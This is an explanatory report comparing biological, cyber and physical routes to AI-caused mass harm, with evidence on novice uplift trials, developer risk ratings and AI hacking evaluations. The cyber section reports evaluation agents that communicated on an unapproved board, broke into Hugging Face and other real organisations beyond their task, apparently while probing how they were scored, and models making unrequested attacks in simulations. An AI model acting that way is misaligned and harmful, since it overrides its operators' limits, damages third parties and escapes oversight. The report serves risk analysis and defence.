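# How AI could cause mass harm: cyber, biological and physical routes compared, and what systems of modest ability could do

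## What a route from AI to mass harm consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to deaths or damage on the scale of a disaster by helping someone make a pathogen, break into computers, disrupt power or water supplies, or direct machines that apply force. Analysts disagree sharply about how serious each of these is, and they often talk past one another. *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, attributes part of the confusion to people having different things in mind, such as benchmark curves, a failed government purchase, or a system that does not exist yet.

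The harm a system can do depends on its access as well as its intelligence. Access means the accounts, equipment, materials and people that the system or its user can already reach or command. A language model that answers chemistry questions better than most chemists can hurt no one if it runs on an isolated computer, with no laboratory, no network connection and nobody reading its output. A simple program that holds the pressure in a chemical plant at a set value contains no knowledge of chemistry, or of anything else, but one wrong number in it could kill everyone on the site.

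### The links, and where they break

A route is the chain of steps that connects an AI system's actions to harm in the world. It has five parts. The first is a trigger, either a goal (a person's or, conceivably, the system's own) or a fault. The second is a workable plan, though a fault doesn't need one. The third is access to the means, and the fourth is execution, which requires getting each step right even when equipment breaks and people interfere. Finally, the harm has to spread or repeat, because most single acts injure only people nearby. For example, an infection passes from person to person, a malicious program copies itself, and one defect can be present in ten thousand identical machines.

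A route succeeds only if every link holds, so its chance of success cannot exceed that of its hardest link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has one chance in a hundred of obtaining the materials it needs and an even chance of devising a sound plan. Its overall chance is then at most one in two hundred. A perfect AI planner could raise that to one in a hundred, but any further gain would require better access to materials. In the chemical plant, the program already has the access it needs and runs its task all day, so a fault is enough to complete the route, without any more intelligence. A route's ability floor is the least ability a system would need to carry it through, given stated access and help. This floor can therefore be very low in one setting and very high in another.

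The Federation of American Scientists uses a similar formula, long familiar in national security, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat is intent times capability. One of its examples is polio. The virus still exists, but vaccination campaigns reduced the risk by sharply cutting people's vulnerability.

The paper calls the formula a heuristic. Read literally, the formula gives a risk of zero wherever nobody intends harm, which cannot be right for the chemical plant. For such cases the paper uses Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. Perrow argued that people should expect accidents, even without malice or negligence, in any system whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose processes are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads faster than operators can diagnose it.

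The other problem is that the factors are not independent. Attackers adapt, so a defence in one place moves the weak point to another. The links of a route also depend on each other. A sufficiently able system might persuade people to give it access, or earn money and hire them, and its intelligence would then make up for weaknesses in links that seem to have little to do with intelligence. People who worry chiefly about the most capable systems and people who worry about ordinary software in dangerous places probably disagree mainly about how much intelligence can make up for in this way.

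### Who acts, and who meant it

An AI can play three roles in a route to mass harm. An *adviser* informs a person who then acts, as when a chatbot helps a user work out why a laboratory culture keeps dying. An *agent* acts by itself through software, for instance by logging in to a company's servers and changing files. A *controller*, such as the program that balances supply and demand on a power grid, already runs equipment.

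The evidence needed depends on whether the system is an adviser, an agent or a controller. An adviser should be measured by uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the system than with other available resources, such as a search engine and a textbook. An agent has to obtain the means of causing harm itself. A controller has them from the day someone installs it, so even a very limited controller deserves attention.

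Harm can also originate in three ways. *Misuse* is harm that a person intends, as when a criminal has a model write the code that locks a hospital's records. *Accident* is harm that nobody intends. On 6 May 2010, one large order in the futures market, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms, wiped almost $1 trillion off US share values, and prices rebounded within half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats this "flash crash" as a precedent for trouble from many interacting systems. The crash killed nobody, but the algorithms that helped cause it were far from generally intelligent. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI acting against its operators' wishes. An example would be damage caused by an agent that had copied itself to outside servers so that staff could not stop it before it finished a task.

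Accidents and loss of control differ only slightly. For Chin, a sudden loss of control requires only that the AI be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. It does not require any intention on the AI's part.

Chin's paper is also one of the few attempts to write such routes down step by step. It traces six routes, dividing each into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence.

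| Risk, in Chin | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model with the relevant capabilities | Release of an agent | Mass injury and deaths |
| Cyber offence | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | A cyberattack | Compromised infrastructure, broken supply chains, international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
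| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | An unstable international situation | Almost any trigger | Conflict and war |

Most of the difficulty lies between the hazard and the event, in the plan, the access and the execution, and it is easy to overlook. Chin concedes that people who argue for the sudden loss of control scenario typically do not spell out the physical pathway, and treat catastrophe as the default once a superintelligence exists. Each pathway given is a single example, with no probability attached.

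Chin also separates unwanted success, where a model succeeds at something people do not want, from failure at something they do want. The three risks that AI companies typically test for (weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control) are all unwanted successes, so it makes sense to test for high capability. None of the six pathways starts with a limited system failing while in charge of machinery. Chin mentions autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, only in a short note as a related risk. These omissions cover much of the harm that a system of modest ability could plausibly do.

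### What "low capability" can mean

People call a system weak for different reasons. It may have *narrow competence*, like a program that can steer a drone very well but do nothing else. It may have *general ability below the frontier* (the best current models), as most small or free chatbots do. Or it may have *weak long-term planning*, so that it answers an expert's question well but does badly on a project that takes weeks.

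How much these weaknesses matter depends on the AI's role. Poor long-range planning almost rules out an agent completing a route with many steps on its own. It matters much less in an adviser, because the human manages the plan, and hardly at all in a controller that repeats the same task every second. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a large gain on a benchmark may not lead to reliable work in the field, and that a failed deployment does not prove that the underlying ability has stalled.

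What counts as "below the frontier" also changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. On that index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a flagship model that Anthropic released in February 2025, scores 142. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model that OpenAI released in March 2026, scores 146. Because the error ranges overlap, it is safest to conclude that OpenAI's small model roughly matched a rival's flagship from thirteen months earlier.

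The models that matter most here are open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. A company can refuse or monitor requests to a model on its own servers, but not to a copy on someone else's machine. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap of 8 index points, or about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months. Hardware is also a small barrier, because models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

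The lag looks longer for hacking skills. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open model. The British government's AI Security Institute tested that model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It found GLM-5.2 about equal to a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, and to one from November 2025 on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that demand long sequences of correct moves. The open model was four months behind on short tasks and seven on long ones, which is some evidence that general ability and long-range planning do not improve together. The institute had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months.

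These figures may understate how far open models trail closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by people who run their own benchmark, concludes from a comparison with private tests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even so, doubling Epoch's four-month estimate gives a gap of only eight months. A finding that only frontier models can do some dangerous thing will probably hold for about a year, unless the route depends on a link that better models do not supply.

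### How much harm counts as mass harm

There is no agreed threshold for mass harm, and published thresholds differ enormously. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

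The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 referred to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison, lists this among the main differences from California's law. An amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) then replaced that definition with California's, which sets the threshold at more than fifty people or more than $1 billion. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's legislators had also lowered their threshold, from more than 100 people in an earlier text, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.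 Legislators reached the figure of fifty through drafting and negotiation rather than from a theory of catastrophe.

Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so the common shorthand of "50 deaths" makes the threshold sound higher than it is. The harm must come from a single incident, not accumulate slowly. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it; or evaded its developer's or user's control. Advice that people could find in substantially the same form elsewhere is exempt, which amounts to a legal test of uplift.

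Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the chemical plant's program falls outside them. But the California text reproduced by AGORA includes a legislative finding that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

Researchers often set the threshold far higher. Chin defines a catastrophe as "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and some surveys ask experts for the odds of human extinction, the highest threshold possible. Several million is tens of thousands of times California's threshold of fifty, and the choice of threshold largely determines what one concludes about modest systems. One accident at a plant can injure fifty people without any spread, but killing several million, short of nuclear war, requires harm that spreads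 or repeats on an enormous scale, and few routes include that last step.

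## The biological route: from advice to a spreading disease

A contagious disease spreads from person to person without further help from whoever released it, so a small group could in principle kill people on a scale that otherwise takes an army. This makes the last step of the biological route unusually reliable, but the earlier steps are much more likely to fail. Somebody has to want to cause an epidemic, find out how, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help with some of these steps much more than others.

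### What an AI can supply at each stage

Most people do not want to commit terrorism, as the researcher David Manheim points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and the few who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will close this gap by making intelligence available to malicious but otherwise average people. The motive would still come from a person in that case, though an AI agent could conceivably form the intention itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any agent has started a weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. For now, AI mainly acts as an adviser on this route.

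The evidence that AI helps is strongest for knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with LLMs scored 28%, and recent LLMs working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A US national commission on biotechnology concluded in 2024 that LLMs did not meaningfully add to the information already available, according to CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, but that conclusion now looks out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology test questions are no longer informative, and that recent gains have come mostly on the hardest ones.

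An AI can help someone research where to find materials, though it cannot supply them. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera counts sourcing as the one difficult step where LLMs help substantially. But a supplier still has to accept the order, which gives society a chance to intervene.

Laboratory work needs hands, equipment and practice. Release poses separate engineering problems. An AI could advise on them, but a release plan is hard to test in advance. A contagious disease spreads without any intelligence guiding it. Because it also spreads indiscriminately, CeSIA thinks it might be strategically useless to states, but still worries that terrorists could want one.

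### Tacit knowledge

The laboratory stage depends on *tacit knowledge*. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) defines this as skills and insights that people find hard to write down or teach because they come from experience, context or muscle memory. For instance, a protocol can tell a beginner to check that cells are healthy, but recognising healthy cells takes practice. According to the Hindustan Times, knowing why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time is another essential skill that nobody can get from a textbook alone. The biological route is therefore partly physical, even when it starts with written advice.

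Jia and her co-authors, who work at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, think that people overrate the protection this gives because they lump easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole protocol reliably and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that inexperience is a poor security strategy because the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills, and they point to the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022. CeSIA's chapter cites an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide could follow even basic virus assembly protocols that year. The two figures are compatible if many graduates can do the individual techniques but few can combine them.

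Olvera's case for the barrier rests on the number of steps. If each of seven steps has an even chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. But that assumes only one try per step. Someone who can tell when a step has failed, and can try it up to three times, has an 87.5% chance of completing each step and about a 39% chance of completing all seven. The result depends on how well a person notices and fixes mistakes, so an AI that is good at troubleshooting could matter more than one that only writes instructions.

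### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised controlled trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either LLMs and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The LLMs were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

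Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was far from statistically significant. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of significance. The LLM group was also about six days faster at that task and had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

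Too few people finished for the main comparison to be very informative. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true figure according to the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with LLMs having somewhat reduced the success rate or having more than doubled it. A much larger effect is unlikely, at least for those LLMs and those users.

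The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had also supplied the materials and a working laboratory, so even the few participants who finished did not show that they could do the same without that help. On the other hand, participants had only eight weeks, received only four hours of training in using LLMs, and were not allowed to study at home.

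People disagree about why the LLMs helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM, which fits the idea that manual skill is hard to learn from text. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND Corporation, found another cause in the transcripts and notebooks. On one of the core tasks, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the LLM group as making the right choices at the planning step, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a design that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a sound plan succeeded. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from a model.

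The 41% is an upper limit, and the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, better models can remove the obstacle of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

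Forecasters still expect slow change. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists and people with strong forecasting records, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 27%, but the actual result was 5%. The virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% from a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. The reanalysis gives some reason to think these forecasts are too low, but it was based on reading transcripts, and nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

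Such trials are slow to arrange. The study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four new frontier models came out while the study was running.

### Trials on paper, and trials with trained users

LLMs look much more helpful when participants only have to plan or answer questions. The table below draws on the comparison of the main human-participant studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) and adds a newer trial from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

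| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 teams, 2024 | On paper | No significant uplift |
| 30 experts with Claude 3, 2024 | On paper | No significant uplift |
| 8 people with Claude, 2025 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 2025 | On paper | Uplift of 2.53 times and 1.70 times |
| 57 novices with several models, 2026 | On a computer | Answers 4.16 times as accurate |
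| 153 novices with mid-2025 models, 2026 | Laboratory | No significant uplift in the main outcome |
| 20 participants with Beam or Kimi K3, 2026 | On paper | No significant difference |

The ratios measure different things, so the rise from 2.53 to 4.16 is not a trend. The contrast between results on paper and in the laboratory is more informative. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports the ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) from a study in which novices had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were making the results worse.

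Beam's developers tested whether their model gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. They concluded that neither model offers material uplift. This conclusion is too strong, because a study with 20 participants and one significant outlier could easily have missed a real effect.

Trained users may matter more than novices, since they can spot a wrong answer and already have some of the skills that a chatbot cannot teach. Anthropic described several exercises with such people in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a safety document published with the model in June 2026. In one exercise, six teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using LLMs, designed a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one.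 Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

That result is striking, but only six teams took part, and they produced plans on paper. In a separate exercise, chemists found that the model's answers sounded equally confident whether it had looked up quantities or invented them. Unlike experts, novices usually can't check such figures, which may be why the model helped more when its user knew more. The METR author argues that researchers should start piloting trials of expert uplift now, though recruiting expert teams and defining success for novel research will be harder.

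In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

### What the developers have concluded

OpenAI first rated a product "High" for biological risk in July 2025, as a precaution. The company had no definite evidence that the system would help a novice make a known threat, but could not rule it out. "High" is one level below "Critical", the top of OpenAI's scale.

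A more recent model, GPT-Rosalind-6, shows how OpenAI arrives at the rating. OpenAI released this biology model to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. It has the same trained parameters as the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses less. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Rosalind answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and Astra 63.3%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Much of that gap presumably reflects willingness to answer, since the underlying model is the same. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raised Rosalind to 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80%. With that adjustment, Rosalind passed the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the "High" rating.

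Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has *CB-1* capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy known weapons with catastrophic potential. It has *CB-2* capabilities if it can replace the scarce expertise that novel weapons require, so that a well-resourced team could do the work without a world-leading specialist.

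In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said it was hard to be fully confident either way. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but it could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. On 1 September Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

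These ratings do not contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues. The companies ask what they can safely rule out, and rely mostly on knowledge tests, planning exercises and expert opinion, whereas the trial counted how many beginners finished a laboratory task. A model could deserve a CB-1 rating even if most novices using it failed to finish such a task. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of how much laboratory work a model can carry out on its own, but only in simulation and with benign organisms.

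Outsiders can check little of this and have to take much of the judgement on trust. At Anthropic, staff and outside experts run the tests, the company's specialists write up the findings, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decision. Many of the tests use a version of the model that does not normally refuse requests, which the public cannot obtain. The panels are also small. The trial of catastrophic biological scenarios had five teams of three, and one chemical trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The company also redacts parts of its published risk reports. Some of this secrecy is justified because the best test questions and the most plausible plans would be dangerous to publish.

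Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but the company reworded it to focus on replacing world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Under the old wording, however, it would have been harder to conclude that a model fell below the threshold if it materially improved expert teams' chances.

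### Biological design models

A system can be very good at one step of this route without general intelligence. Biological design models, for example, learn from DNA or protein sequences the way chatbots learn from text, and propose new sequences. They cannot plan a project or hold a conversation, and some are small compared with frontier LLMs.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They released the study in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*, 16 of the 285 designs they built and tested produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus, and one contained a protein swap that human engineers had tried without success.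 According to Dima (2026), in *Lumea științei, în fața unei premiere istorice*, the models' developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, animals or plants from the training data. Other developers could include them.

The usual objection is that design is rarely the bottleneck. Dangerous pathogens already exist, and someone who could not grow a known one would gain nothing from a design for a new one. The Stanford result partly supports this. About 94% of the designs failed, and finding the ones that worked took a skilled team and a well-equipped laboratory, so using a design model in this way adds to the laboratory work.

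Design could matter more to a capable team that wanted a new biological agent or wanted to avoid being identified. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI could design biological agents that escape existing methods of tracing an attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. General AI agents might also make design tools easier to use. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes AI agents that can operate protein design tools effectively but apply them inconsistently. For now, a narrow design model needs only modest ability to help with its own step, and it does almost nothing for the others.

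### Safeguards on this route

The first safeguards come from developers, who train models to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers to catch what gets through, and reserve the most capable versions for vetted users. But in the trial by Zhang's team, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. A model's behaviour can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond to 542 biology prompts. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. None of the developers' safeguards constrain a modified open-weight model on someone's own computer. In June 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards, according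 to Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear*.

Screening of DNA orders takes place at the materials stage, so it applies whether or not the customer used an AI model. A company that makes synthetic DNA compares each order with sequences of concern and checks who is buying. In November 2026 *Science* reported that the United States had imposed new rules on such orders, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Screening protects only to the extent that suppliers do it. A check against known sequences may also miss a new design, so design models could matter more for getting around safeguards than for making a disease worse. Desktop machines that print DNA, which CeSIA expects to spread, would also let users bypass the supplier unless the machines' makers build in a check.

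Screening doesn't stop everyone either. RAND's analysts argue that no single safeguard is enough and propose several layers, from restricting access to deterrence. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but deterrence is the main option against a government with its own laboratories. Anthropic also thinks that, despite its own security, a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the model.

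The last safeguard to act is disease surveillance, in which doctors and laboratories look for unusual infections so that health authorities can isolate patients and start work on tests and vaccines. It works against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks, whether or not an AI was involved. Better tools may help. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But surveillance cannot prevent the first infections, and Covid-19 spread around the world even though health authorities knew of it within weeks.

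## The cyber route: what AI systems can break into, and what digital attacks have cost

An AI can carry out a cyberattack itself as well as advise a human attacker, whereas an AI that helps with biology needs a person to do the physical work. Attackers can usually reach the target over a network, and most of the work is reading text and issuing commands, which language models do well.

Attempts are also cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the computing cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models. Feedback is fast too, since a failed command usually returns an error within seconds, whereas a biologist may wait days to learn that a culture has died. Once one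 copy of an agent works, running a thousand more takes only computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can break into one organisation in a hundred. If its user points it at 10,000 organisations, it will get into about a hundred, and the user doesn't need to know beforehand which ones.

The difficulty comes later, because a hacker who has taken over a company's network has not yet hurt anyone.

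### What AI systems can break into

AISI measures hacking ability partly with short puzzles, in which a model must find and use a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Real attacks chain many such steps together, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

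AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, designed around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Both versions had the same name, so a safety assessment can go out of date even if the developer has not announced a new model.

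These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The agents started with access, nobody was defending the machines, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself.

AISI also estimates each model's *time horizon* for hacking, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

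The exact rate is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few humans have been timed on them. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. AISI also caps how much text a model can process on each task, so its results understate what the models can do. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

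In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a network that partly addresses the complaint that the earlier ones were too easy. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

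Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier networks.

This still doesn't show that an AI can break into any well-defended company. A setup error placed the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any passwords, so the test mostly measures what happens after an intruder gets in. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching, and some standard protections were off. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack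 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models might do better with a bigger budget or a human guide.

Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That seems reasonable, since many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

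OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its top risk level. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named it the company's first model at that level, seven months after its first "High" one. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI restricts the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. AISI tested both Astra models without these safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat its result.

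### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Some of the best evidence about real systems comes from tests that went wrong. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

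METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Malicious code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

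AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents the institute had given internet access took sustained action against real people, going beyond what their task required. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

These break-ins fall somewhere between accident and loss of control, because the operators made mistakes in setting up the tests and the agents then went beyond what the operators wanted. They were not misuse, since nobody intended them. An agent can attack a real company without aiming to do harm, for example while trying to understand its score. But these agents were taking part in hacking tests, so the incidents are weaker evidence of how often an agent doing office work would attack someone. The companies reported damage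 to computer systems, which falls far short of mass harm.

More able models may attack targets outside their task more often. In an AISI simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off completed an unrequested attack on such targets in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A weaker model may stay within its limits only because it can't get past them, so this comparison doesn't show that Astra is more inclined to break rules.

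### Attacks by people with AI tools

Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Greater awareness may explain some of that rise, but probably not all of it, because the tools have improved so much.

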